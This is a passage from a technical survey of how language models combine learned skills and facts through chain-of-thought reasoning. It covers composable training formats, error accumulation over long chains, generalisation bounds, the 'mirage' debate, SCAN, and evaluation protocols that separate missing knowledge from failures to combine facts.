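Developers cannot write worked solutions for every combination of skills, so it would be useful if steps learned for single skills combined without further help. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, tested this on pretrained models with 7 billion parameters, using at most 500 worked examples per skill. Three of the skills were naming the next letter of the alphabet, joining letters together, and multiplication with the number that a computer uses to represent a letter. The test questions required two skills, and no training example combined them. The table gives the scores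 of Qwen 2.5:

| Skills combined | Untrained, prompt with answers only | Untrained, prompt with worked steps | Trained on ordinary steps | Trained on "composable" steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter and multiplication | 2.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 96.3% |
| Joining and next letter | 0% | 0% | 60.9% | 63.3% |
| Joining and multiplication | 2.7% | 21.3% | 72.1% | 74.3% |

"Untrained" here means without the extra training on these skills. The first two columns are for the same model, so the difference between them is the effect of the prompt. That effect was about 19 points for joining and multiplication, and zero for the other two pairs. Crediting chain-of-thought prompting with the whole rise from 2.7% to 72.1% would overstate its effect by about 50 points.

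Training on ordinary worked examples failed almost completely on the first pair. Every response contained the steps for multiplication, but none also contained the steps for the other skill. The model had learned two separate routines, each starting right after the question and ending with an answer, and its training included no examples of one routine following another.

The composable format addresses this by putting a string of random letters between the question and the worked steps in some training examples, with labels marking the earlier part and the final part. This teaches the model to write the steps for a skill after other text as well as directly after a question. In the test, the first label prompts the model to begin, and the second prompts it to continue once it has finished. Random letters worked better as a stand-in than more realistic text. On the first pair, 98.9% of the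 responses now used both skills.

Some of this improvement may come from the second label, which changes how the model answers by making it continue after its first routine. Using that label requires someone to know in advance how many skills the question needs. When the researchers trained a separate model for each skill and merged their parameters, the format lowered the score for joining and next letter from 54.8% to 19.2%. On a broader set of mathematics problems, it raised the score only from 44.6% to 46.5%.

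The visible steps also did not reliably show what the model had done. With ordinary training, 72% of the answers on joining and multiplication were correct, but only 32% of the responses showed the steps for both skills.

Further training on a small set of composite questions improved models trained in either format. Yin and colleagues gave the models up to 500 such questions with answers but no steps, then trained them on their own solutions that reached the right answer. On questions combining joining and next letter, the score rose from 60.9% to 82.1% with ordinary steps and from 63.3% to 86.9% with composable ones. The original model scored only 31.9% when trained directly on the answers.

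### What the training data have to cover

Correct bridge entities, complete steps and a format that lets one routine follow another all improve transfer, but they cannot easily replace practice with the relations and operations that a question needs. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, using invented biographies and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their questions had two to five hops and required the model to combine memorised facts with facts in the prompt. All the training examples contained written steps.

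| Test questions | Trained on questions that mix memory and prompt | Trained on memory questions and prompt questions separately |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar sequence of relations, new people | 90% | 35% |
| New sequence of familiar relations | 76% | 28% |
| At least one relation absent from all training questions | 18% | 24% |

Written steps transferred fairly well to the test in the second row, which the Lima example describes, but poorly to relations that no training question had used.

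Cheng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the models only for correct final answers to mixed questions. The models that had trained on the two kinds of question separately improved greatly. Those that had started with mixed questions gained almost nothing and ended up behind on unfamiliar relations regardless of the amount of data, so the order of training matters as well as its content.

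*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* seems to conflict with this result, but both studies support including chains in the training data. The paper reports that training on whole chains of string operations leads to better generalisation than training on single operations. When the reinforcement learning stage left out an operation, training on chains that used it restored the model's ability to combine it with others, but training on it alone did not. The "atomic" skills of Cheng and colleagues were answering from memory and answering from the prompt, and the questions for each already had two to five hops. Their models had therefore trained on chains before they had to mix the two sources.

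The best results in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* came from training on worked chains that together covered every operation, followed by reinforcement learning on combinations missing from those chains. New operations remain a problem even after such training. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training models to build a simple data structure transferred only weakly to building a related one that required an additional operation.

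The benefit of training on worked steps also depends on what the model learned earlier. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models that lack certain reasoning habits gain less from the same later training, and earlier exposure to text rich in such reasoning increases the gain. Two models that start with similar scores can therefore respond very differently to the same worked examples.

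## When step-by-step answers still fail

A model that writes out its steps can still make a mistake at any of them. If each step has an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten steps of a chain are right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, this rises to about 90%. A model that has learned every fact it needs and follows the right method can therefore still often get long questions wrong.

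### How errors accumulate

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this arithmetic around to ask how long a chain can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, its chance of getting every step right falls below 50% at the 14th step. At 99% accuracy per step, this happens at the 69th step, and at 99.9%, at the 693rd. A gain in per-step accuracy that looks negligible on short questions can therefore make a large difference on long ones.

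The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the chain and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a very simple task. They gave the models a list of words, with a number for each word. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, kept its total correct through all 15 turns in fewer than half of its runs.

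Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the text grew longer and partly because the models' own mistakes made further mistakes more likely. When the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with ones that contained more errors, its accuracy at turn 100 dropped further, even for larger models. Earlier errors did not have this effect on reasoning models. In 2025, GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one response, while DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer without written reasoning.

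Self-correction can offset some of the errors that accumulate over many steps. If a model with 95% accuracy per step repaired half of its mistakes and never spoiled a correct step, its accuracy per step would rise to 97.5%, and its success rate over ten steps would rise from 60% to 78%. But *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their answers by rereading them without outside feedback, and sometimes make them worse. It describes a comparison in which a model with 66% accuracy repaired 27% of its errors, while one with 94% accuracy repaired 17%. The stronger model may have had mostly difficult errors left.

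Repeated sampling is another remedy. In self-consistency, a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. This typically adds 10 to 20 percentage points to step-by-step scores, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Voting on every step can help more. If a model makes three independent attempts at each step, and each attempt is right 95% of the time, at least two will be right on 99.3% of steps, and on all ten steps of a ten-step problem 93% of the time. If it instead makes three attempts at the whole problem, at least two will be right only 65% of the time, although more attempts help if the wrong answers differ from one another.

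Voting fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. If it gets a step right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, three votes lower its accuracy to 35%, and 101 votes lower it to about 2%.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces have to swap places. They gave the models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh prompt. Most moves were almost always right, but at a few positions the models were wrong more than half the time. With 11 pieces on each side (143 moves), voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76%. With 12 pieces on each side (168 moves), voting raised the rate only from 0% to 16%.

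Pushkin and Abbé raised the two scores to 100% and 56% by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, and by combining predictions from neighbouring positions. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, and the model may then detect the error. The difficult positions also differed from model to model, so most of these failures were not due to the puzzle itself.

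### A limit on the total error

The bound of Yao and colleagues did not describe how errors build up over many steps. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove one that does. In simplified notation, it is

$$R_{final} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl(R_i + \Delta_i\bigr).$$

- R_final is the model's average loss on the final answer when it writes the whole chain itself.
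- T is the number of steps and k the number of tokens in each step.
- B is the largest loss that a single token can have.
- R_i is the average loss on step i in the training data, with everything before that step correct.
- Δ_i measures how much step i in the new task differs from step i in training. It is the largest difference in loss between the two for any model of the kind considered, and it is zero if the steps are alike.

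The proof is based on the first mistake in the chain. A model that always chooses the most probable token makes a mistake only if the correct token has a probability of at most one half. That token then has a loss of at least log 2, so the average loss over the step's k tokens is at least (log 2)/k. If a step's average loss is low, mistakes there must be rare. Adding up the chances of a first mistake at each step limits the chance of any mistake.

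Adding up the error rates of the steps gives an upper limit on the overall failure rate, even if the errors are not independent. For ten steps that are each right 95% of the time, this limit is 50%, while the failure rate would be about 40% if the errors were independent. For more than 20 such steps, the limit exceeds 100% and is useless.

The full formula is looser still. With 20 tokens per step, it gives a guarantee only if the losses of all the steps add up to less than about 0.035. It is still useful because it contains no term for whether the model has seen the whole combination before. The combination can therefore be new, as long as every step resembles one from training and the model is good at each.

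Each R_i is an average over all possible examples, which researchers have to estimate from a limited number. With n examples per step, the extra uncertainty grows with √(T/n) rather than with T, because the same model handles every step and learns from all the examples together.

The bound applies to supervised training on visible steps, but not to reinforcement learning or to methods that search among several chains when the model answers. It also assumes that a chain cannot recover from its first mistake, and it does not describe how a model behaves once its own text contains errors.

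### Practising operations one at a time

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with Atom-Task, in which a model applies a series of operations to a string of Greek letters. The five operations reverse the string, swap letters in fixed pairs, double every letter, remove repeats, or move the first letter to the end. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short series and tested it on longer ones. One version of the training data contained the result of each operation and the other only the final string. The table gives the accuracy by the number of operations in the test:

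| Training examples | Trained to write steps? | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | Yes | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| | No | 11% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Three operations | Yes | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| | No | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |
| Three and five operations | Yes | 100% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| | No | 51% | 27% | 12% | 6% |

These figures show the effect of chain-of-thought training, not of the prompt alone.

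The first row also shows that the simple arithmetic can overestimate accuracy. The model completed three operations 92% of the time, which predicts 77% for nine, but it completed nine only 22% of the time. It had been trained on single operations, and it could start a chain but became less reliable as the chain grew. Training on three operations instead, with about the same total number of steps, largely solved this.

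In another experiment, the researchers omitted one operation from all the longer training examples, so that the model practised it only on its own. With written steps, accuracy was still 94% to 99.5% on three operations and 67% to 87% on nine, depending on which operation was omitted. The longer tests are better evidence because more of their questions probably included the omitted operation. If the tests used all five operations equally often, about half of the three-step questions would not include it, compared with only 13% of the nine-step ones. Without written steps, the model scored 10% on nine operations when the omitted one was moving the first letter to the end, and 2% when it was removing repeats.

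The written steps also had to record the model's place in the task. In the usual format, each step repeated the current string and listed the remaining operations. When the researchers removed this information, average accuracy hardly changed on three operations (97% to 96%) but fell from 85% to 68% on seven. Nadgir and colleagues had found much the same with equations.

Liang and colleagues also trained models on school mathematics. After training on worked solutions, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 79% on GSM8K, the same score Yao and colleagues had reported in an earlier study. But Yao and colleagues measured 15% before training, and Liang and colleagues measured 64%. The difference probably comes from how the two groups prompted or scored the untrained model. If so, most of the gain in the earlier study came from eliciting ability the model already had.

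### The "mirage" experiments

Other experiments with letter operations seem to show the opposite of Atom-Task. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that written steps work only on questions that closely resemble the training data. They trained models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch so that they knew exactly what each model had seen.

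The researchers used two main operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet, which turns APPL into NCCY. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPL into PPLA. Every training example applied two operations and showed the string produced by the first. They then changed the task, the length or the format.

For the changes of task, they also fine-tuned two pretrained models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The table gives the share of responses in which both the steps and the answer were right:

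| Test | Trained from scratch | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair of operations as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 0.01% | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| Pair with one new operation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pair of new operations | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the new pair was the alphabet shift applied twice, the models trained from scratch always wrote the correct intermediate string but almost always gave the wrong final answer. In training, they had only seen the alphabet shift followed by the other operation, and they seem to have applied that operation instead of the second shift.

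In another test, the models had seen two operations in one order and had to apply them in the other. They got every answer right, even though all their written steps were wrong. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so a model that repeated the order it had seen still produced the right string. Pruthi and colleagues had found the same weakness in tests without written steps. When Zhao and colleagues used two operations whose order does matter, accuracy fell to zero.

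Changes of length were just as damaging. Models trained on strings of four letters got none right with three or five, and tended to add or drop letters until there were four. The two pretrained models, fine-tuned on two operations, scored 0% on a single operation and at most 0.3% on three. To change the format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question. With 5% noise, Llama's accuracy fell from 100% to 32% and Qwen's to 10%.

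A model learned a new pair after very little further training on it. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that training extends the range of familiar patterns without producing a general ability to reason. They conclude that apparently structured reasoning can be a "mirage" that comes from patterns in the training data rather than from logical inference.

### Objections to the mirage

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects to this conclusion. He points out that the study's model had about 600,000 parameters and doubts that the results carry over to models thousands of times larger. He also argues that the task leaves no room for reasoning. A reasoning model often stops, doubts its approach and tries another, but shifting letters only requires following a fixed procedure. He adds that people also do badly outside their field, so failing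 on unfamiliar problems does not show that a model's reasoning is fake.

The objection about size is much weaker now that the paper includes models with up to 14 billion parameters that fail in much the same way. But the larger models had also learned the task from narrow training on a fixed format, so their failures show that such training generalises badly, without showing that written steps do so in general. The objection about the task still applies, because none of the experiments gave a model a reason to change its approach.

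### New combinations and new steps

The two studies agree that step-by-step answers can fail when a step is itself new. Zhao and colleagues' models scored zero on operations they had never seen, and Liang and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee if Δ is large for even one step. Cheng and colleagues' models also did far better on new sequences of familiar relations than on relations missing from all their training questions.

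Results on new combinations of familiar operations range from almost 0% to 87%, most likely because the training data differed. Zhao and colleagues' models never practised an operation on its own. Two operations make only four possible pairs, and the models saw at most three, so they could score perfectly in training by learning three fixed routines. In Atom-Task, the model practised all five operations separately and also saw a thousand longer chains. Learning each operation as a reusable step was probably the easier way to fit those data.

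Whether a question requires a new combination of old steps or a new step also depends on how much of the text a model uses. In training, Zhao and colleagues' models had applied the alphabet shift as a second operation, but never after another alphabet shift. The test would have contained nothing new for a model that used only the current string and the next operation, but the sequence would have been unfamiliar to a model that used the whole question.

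The two papers' theories differ in the same way. Both give an upper limit on the error, but the limit from Zhao and colleagues depends on the distance between whole training problems and whole test problems. For a combination that never occurs in training, this distance is at its maximum and the limit exceeds the largest possible loss, so the limit is consistent with complete failure but does not imply it. Liang and colleagues compare individual steps, so their limit can stay low for the same test.

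Practising single steps is not always enough, however. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, models learned to insert and delete items in data structures such as lists and trees. Rewarding a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for single operations hardly improved its results on mixed series of operations, while rewarding it for whole series improved its results on both. The difference was largest when the model had to work out several branches separately and then merge them. The model was nearly perfect at single operations, but when it had practised only those, its score soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew larger.

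The paper explains this with an upper bound on the failure rate for a chain, equal to the error rate on single operations multiplied by a coverage factor. This factor is at least the number of steps, and it grows further if the chain leads to situations that were rare in single-operation training, such as deleting from a list the model has just changed. A model can therefore be accurate on a step in isolation but less accurate on the same step in the middle of a chain.

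Models given supervised training on written solutions did well on problems of familiar size but much worse on larger ones, while reinforcement learning generalised better to the larger problems. Zhao et al. and Liang et al. both used supervised training, so their results may understate what current reasoning models can do.

### SCAN and the choice of steps

In an early example from SCAN, the test with commands such as "jump twice", the kind of steps mattered more than whether there were any. In SCAN's length split, the training commands produce up to 22 actions and the test commands produce more. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80% of the test commands also contain a phrase such as "run around left thrice", which takes 24 actions by itself and so never appears in training. The best score in the original study was 20.8%.

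Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried the length split on three versions of GPT-3 without any further training. They compared three prompts:

- The standard prompt showed 14 commands with their translations into actions.
- The chain-of-thought prompt showed the same 14 commands with the reasoning behind each translation.
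- The least-to-most prompts first showed the model how to break a command into shorter ones, using eight examples. The model then translated the parts in order, with the same 14 examples and its own earlier answers in view.

For "look around right thrice and walk twice", for instance, the model would translate "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice", as *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) explains. The accuracies were:

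| Prompt | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4% | 6% | 16.7% |
| Chain of thought | 0% | 0% | 16.2% |
| Least-to-most | 60.7% | 76% | 99.7% |

Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not help. An evaluator who had tried only the first two prompts could easily have concluded that the best model could not do the task. This model's 13 errors with least-to-most prompting were near misses, in which it miscounted a "twice" or "thrice" or treated "after" as "and".

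Least-to-most prompting also helped on a task other than SCAN. Zhou and colleagues asked code-davinci-002 to join the last letters of several words, with examples of only two and three words in the prompt. The standard prompt always failed. As the number of words rose from four to twelve, accuracy fell from 84% to 32% with chain-of-thought prompting and from 94% to 74% with least-to-most prompting. The model almost always found the right letters but sometimes dropped or repeated one when joining them. Least-to-most prompting made these errors rarer by having the model add one letter at a time to an answer it already had.

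People disagree about what such a jump means. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on compositionality, mentions the view that an ability so dependent on the prompt is too fragile to be genuine competence. But the prompts did not change the model's parameters, so it must already have been able to carry out each part. The prompts did give it a great deal of help with the rules. SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules, and Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 examples to cover the meaning of all its commands. The result therefore shows that the model could apply rules it was given, but leaves open whether it could discover them.

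SCAN has lost most of its value for testing large models because a model solved it in 2022 and its rules now appear in training text. It remains useful for testing small models trained from scratch.

*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) argues that no finite benchmark can show that a model has learned a compositional rule, because a different function can agree with the rule on every question tested and differ from it on longer ones. It describes a model that learned to handle nested phrases only up to the depth in its extra training data. The argument relies on the limits of what a model can compute in a single pass (the class TC⁰), so it applies less directly to models that write out steps. For many practical purposes, it is enough to know that a model succeeds at the lengths that matter.

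### When steps cost more than they gain

Writing out steps splits a problem into easier questions, but the model has to get each one right. To work out 7 × 26, a model might calculate 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets the answer right about 96% of the time. Writing the steps improves accuracy if the model would otherwise be right less than 96% of the time, but not if it has memorised the product.

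Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, turn this trade-off into a theory. They show that the error of a step-by-step answer is at most the sum of two parts:

- The oracle-trajectory risk is the error on the last question if everything before it was right. In the example, this is the chance of getting 140 + 42 wrong. It is small if the last question resembles the training data, which is where the benefit of steps comes from.
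- The trajectory-mismatch risk is the error that comes from arriving at the wrong last question. A model that calculates 7 × 6 as 48 will go on to add 140 and 48, and even a perfect addition gives the wrong answer.

The size of the second part depends on how sensitive the process is to small errors. Let φ be the most by which a difference between two questions can grow in the model's answers, and δ the most by which differences in earlier questions and answers can grow in the next question. In the main case (φ at least 1 or δ at most 1), the errors over K steps grow by a factor of

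$$\alpha_K = \frac{1-(\phi\delta)^{K-1}}{1-\phi\delta},$$

or K − 1 if φδ is exactly 1. With 11 steps, this gives a factor of about 2 if φδ is 0.5, exactly 10 if it is 1, and 1,023 if it is 2. Errors can thus die out, add up or explode, depending on the task and the model. If φ is below 1 but δ is above it, they can explode even when the product is less than 1, because each question can distort the next one directly.

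If this sensitivity has no limit, the resulting error can be as large as the loss function allows, even when the model's individual answers are all very nearly right and it would answer the correct last question perfectly. These are worst cases, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

The theory suits calculations better than questions about people. An estimate that is slightly off may still lead to an answer that is nearly right. But if a model writes the wrong name for Russ's spouse, there is no reason to expect that person's birthplace to be anywhere near Showing. For such questions, the first mistake usually makes the final answer wrong, as Liang and colleagues assume.

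In some experiments, intermediate steps made answers worse. Prystawski and colleagues found that estimates from only one or two chains were worse than direct answers. In preliminary tests for the study of data structures, requiring models to report their intermediate results lowered the accuracy of their final answers. A fixed format can hinder a model that would otherwise choose its own steps.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues assume that the model gives the same answer every time, takes a fixed number of steps and already has a correct way of dividing the question. On SCAN, success depended almost entirely on dividing the commands correctly, since the best GPT-3 model could translate almost every command once eight examples had shown it where to divide them.

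## Telling missing knowledge from a failure to combine it

A direct score overstates how well a model combines facts if the model had memorised some answers or could guess them from part of the question. It also understates what the model knows if the model had every fact it needed but could not combine them without writing out the steps. Both can happen in the same test, so a direct score of 30% could come from a model that combines facts on 30% of the questions or from one that never combines them and guesses well.

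The compositionality gap partly separates missing knowledge from a failure to combine it, because it leaves out questions for which the model lacks a fact. But it counts every correct answer to a composite question as a successful combination, and one correct reply as proof that the model knows a fact. Researchers have since adopted stricter criteria for both.

### Correct answers that need no combining

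A model can correctly answer "In which country were the Summer Olympics held in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" without using the bridge entity, 1984. The answer is the United States, and because Johansson is American, her name and that country appear together in many documents. The United States has also hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so it is the best guess even for a model that ignores Johansson.

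In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) use this example to introduce SOCRATES, a set of two-hop questions designed to exclude such shortcuts. They dropped questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, since a model could have memorised the association. They also removed cases in which a model could guess the answer from only part of the question, much as Biran and colleagues had done.

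The remaining direct scores depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models correctly answered over 80% of the questions whose bridge entity was a country, but only about 6% of those where it was a year. GPT-4o scored 7.6% overall when answering directly and 92.8% with written steps. Tests that allowed shortcuts gave direct scores about three times as high. These models all date from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

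An average over such questions is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the proportion of each type. A model that scored 80% on questions involving countries and 6% on questions involving years would average 43% on a test with equal numbers of each, and about 13% if nine in ten questions involved years.

Yang and colleagues found that the bridge entity could be read from the hidden states more often for the types of question that models answered well. It is less clear why countries should be easier than years. Ordinary text may often refer to a country indirectly and then say something about it, as in "the capital of the country where she was born", which would train the model to use facts about countries as a second step. Text probably provides less of this training for years.

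The filter keeps only questions whose starting entity and answer rarely appear together, and the experiments on locality suggest that these are the hardest to answer directly. A SOCRATES score therefore measures how well a model combines facts without help from associations, and it probably understates how often the model would answer everyday composite questions correctly. The filter also cannot guarantee that the two names never appeared together in a company's private training data, a problem Balesni and colleagues avoided by inventing the facts.

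Shortcuts also matter for editing what a model knows. Yang and colleagues point out that if a model has stored the answer to a composite question separately, correcting one of the atomic facts will not correct that answer.

### Two gates before the composite question

*Composition Collapse* concentrates on the other assumption, that one correct reply shows knowledge. It proposes what it calls a double-gate protocol. Take the question of which came first, the end of the First World War or the discovery of penicillin:

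1. The evaluator asks for each date in several different wordings (four in the main benchmark). The model has to answer correctly every time.
2. The evaluator asks each sub-question on its own, in the form in which the composite question needs it. The model has to get all of them right.
3. The evaluator asks the composite question, and counts the result only if the model has passed both gates.

The outcome is the residual composition failure rate:

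$$R = \frac{\text{composite questions answered wrongly after passing both gates}}{\text{composite questions that passed both gates}}$$

Asking for each fact in several wordings removed another 15% to 44% of the composite questions, depending on the model, compared with checking the sub-questions alone. It also lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points overall, so some apparent failures to combine facts were due to unreliable recall.

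A further test used events from after the models' training data ended. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 still answered 33% of the single-fact questions correctly, perhaps because the marking accepted years that were off by one. But no composite question passed the gates for any model, since the gates check every fact in four wordings and lucky guesses are unlikely to pass them all.

A model can also fail the gates on facts it has learned, so a failure does not show that the knowledge is missing. Almost all the models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions failed them. The basic version of Llama 3 got 0% of the single-fact questions right and the basic version of Mistral got 5%, which *Composition Collapse* treats as missing knowledge. But Llama 3 has very likely learned when the telephone was invented. These models may have failed because the prompt required a particular answer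 format, an instruction that such models often ignore. After reinforcement learning on just 210 composite questions, Mistral passed both gates on 34 of the four-fact questions, and so little training is unlikely to have taught it the dates.

### Equal knowledge, different failure rates

The most striking result in *Composition Collapse* concerns three models that knew single facts about equally well. Qwen3 had been trained by reinforcement learning on answers that could be checked, Qwen2.5 on human preferences, and DeepHermes 3 by imitating written reasoning. The composite questions asked which of two events came first, and the events were more than 50 years apart. The last column gives the range of failure rates that is compatible with so few questions, at the usual 95% level:

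| Model | Single-fact questions answered correctly | Failures among questions that passed both gates | Failure rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 87.7% | 0 of 17 | 0% | 0–20% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 89.9% | 3 of 25 | 12% | 3–31% |
| DeepHermes 3, 8 billion | 88.0% | 9 of 19 | 47% | 24–71% |

The samples are too small to show whether Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 differ. If they were equally likely to fail, all three failures would still come from Qwen2.5 about one time in five. The difference between Qwen3 and DeepHermes is much harder to attribute to chance, because if those two were equally likely to fail, all nine failures would come from DeepHermes only about one time in a thousand.

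Its size is another matter. The same work includes three other sets of questions, mostly with many more questions per model:

| Questions | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | DeepHermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two events far apart in time (17 to 25 per model) | 0% | 12% | 47% |
| Short chains of well-known facts (360 per model) | 0% | 11% | 16% |
| Scientific and historical facts (88 to 100 per model) | 21% | 27% | 24% |
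| Harder short chains (88 for Qwen3) | 3% | 50% | 40% |

Qwen3 has the lowest failure rate in every row, but its lead over DeepHermes ranges from 3 to 47 points. Whether Qwen2.5 or DeepHermes fails less often depends on the questions. The results support the claim that models with equal knowledge can differ in how well they combine it, but 47% is a poor estimate of how often DeepHermes fails.

The marking adds to the uncertainty because it was done by another language model. In a sample checked by a person, that model accepted only 57% of the answers the person considered correct, and only 24% for Qwen2.5. The sample deliberately included many doubtful cases, so marking was probably better on the rest, but rejecting correct answers makes failure rates too high and can affect some models more than others. In a separate review of 251 apparent failures, 70 were problems of format or scoring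 in which the model's reasoning was largely correct.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that knowledge and combination can come apart. The researchers started with Qwen2.5 and trained copies of it on the same questions in three ways:

| Further training | Single-fact questions answered correctly | Failure rate on four-fact questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 69.8% |
| Correct answers | 85.3% | 63.8% |
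| Worked reasoning and answers | 85.8% | 76.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.1% | 24.5% |

Reinforcement learning cut the failure rate by nearly two thirds while the model's knowledge of single facts stayed about the same. The gain carried over only weakly to longer questions. Training on questions about two and four facts lowered the failure rate on eight-fact questions from 81% to 74%. A larger training run that included eight-fact questions lowered it to 36%.

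The questions also differ from the one about Russ's spouse in having no bridge entity. A model needs two dates to say which of two events came first, but it doesn't need one date to find the other. As in the age comparisons of Wang and colleagues, it can look up both facts at once, so a model that does well on these questions may still be unable to follow a chain of facts.

### What written steps recover

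The standard prompt in *Composition Collapse* let the model write one to four sentences of reasoning before its answer, so the failure rates above are not strictly those of direct answering. The researchers also tried stricter prompts with Qwen2.5, on 122 questions of various lengths that had passed the gate for stable recall:

| Prompt | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| One to four sentences, then the answer | 26.2% | 3.3% |
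| Only the answer, in a fixed format | 19.7% | 25.4% |
| No instruction to reason and no fixed format | 15.6% | 45.9% |

Removing the few sentences of reasoning lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, but it made the model far more likely to say it had insufficient evidence. The prompt included this reply as an option if the model was uncertain. If a test counts such replies as wrong without listing them separately, readers could mistake the model's caution for missing knowledge. The three prompts produced the same answer to only 24 of the 122 questions.

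Longer reasoning had a much larger effect on Qwen3. With its reasoning mode on, the model corrected 23 of 32 failures (72%): 13 of 18 on four-fact questions, 7 of 10 on six-fact questions and 3 of 4 on eight-fact questions. It had no failures to correct on two-fact questions. The benefit varied by task. Reasoning lowered the failure rate to 4% on questions that asked the model to put events in order, but the rate was still 53% on questions about which event came after another.

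Qwen2.5 has no such mode, so the researchers prompted it to work step by step:

| Facts needed | Failure rate with the standard prompt | Failure rate with the step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0% (25 questions) | 12.5% (16 questions) |
| 4 | 69.8% (53) | 39.3% (28) |
| 6 | 78.9% (38) | 68.8% (16) |
| 8 | 81.1% (37) | 55.6% (9) |

On two-fact questions, the model failed about as often with steps (2 of 16) as without them (3 of 25). Steps helped on longer questions, but the two columns do not cover the same questions. The new prompt also lowered the model's accuracy on single facts from 90% to 80%, so fewer composite questions passed the check that the model knew each fact. If the facts it lost were the more obscure ones, the remaining questions may have been easier. To measure how many failures to combine facts are fixed by steps, an evaluator should decide once which questions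 the model has the knowledge for, then ask exactly those questions with and without steps.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator writes 200 composite questions and a model passes both gates on 120 of them. The evaluator asks these 120 twice. The model gets 18 right when answering directly and 102 right when answering step by step:

$$\text{direct score} = \frac{18}{120} = 15\%, \qquad \text{step-by-step score} = \frac{102}{120} = 85\%.$$

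The model failed 120 − 18 = 102 questions when it answered directly (it is a coincidence that this equals the number it got right with steps). If it also got all 18 of its direct successes right with steps, the other 84 correct answers were recoveries:

$$\text{share of failures recovered} = \frac{102-18}{102} = \frac{84}{102} \approx 82\%.$$

Suppose a model answers 18 questions correctly when prompted directly and 102 on the same test with chain-of-thought prompting. It must have corrected at least 84 of its earlier failures. If it got five of the original 18 wrong the second time, it must have corrected 89, and if it got all 18 wrong, it must have corrected 102. The evaluator can't tell from the two scores alone which of these happened, and so needs each question's result under both prompts.

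Assuming that steps spoiled nothing, the 200 questions divide as follows:

| Result | Questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Did not pass both gates | 80 | A fact is missing or unreliable, or the evaluator failed to bring it out |
| Right both ways | 18 | The model combined the facts internally or used a shortcut |
| Right only with steps | 84 | The model knows the facts but needs to write |
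| Wrong both ways | 18 | The model knows the facts but makes mistakes even with steps, or the marking is wrong |

The model had shown that it knew all the facts behind 60% of the 200 questions, and it could work out the answers to at least 51%. An evaluator who asked all 200 directly, without any gates, might find 18 correct answers and report a score of 9%, which would make the model seem to know little about the subject.

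The evaluator should also check whether the 18 direct successes relied on shortcuts. Suppose the model still answers 6 of these questions correctly when the first part of each is removed. Leaving out those 6 lowers the direct score to 12 of 114, or about 11%, but the step-by-step score only to 96 of 114, or 84%. Shortcuts usually distort a low direct score more than a high step-by-step score because they account for a larger share of the direct successes.

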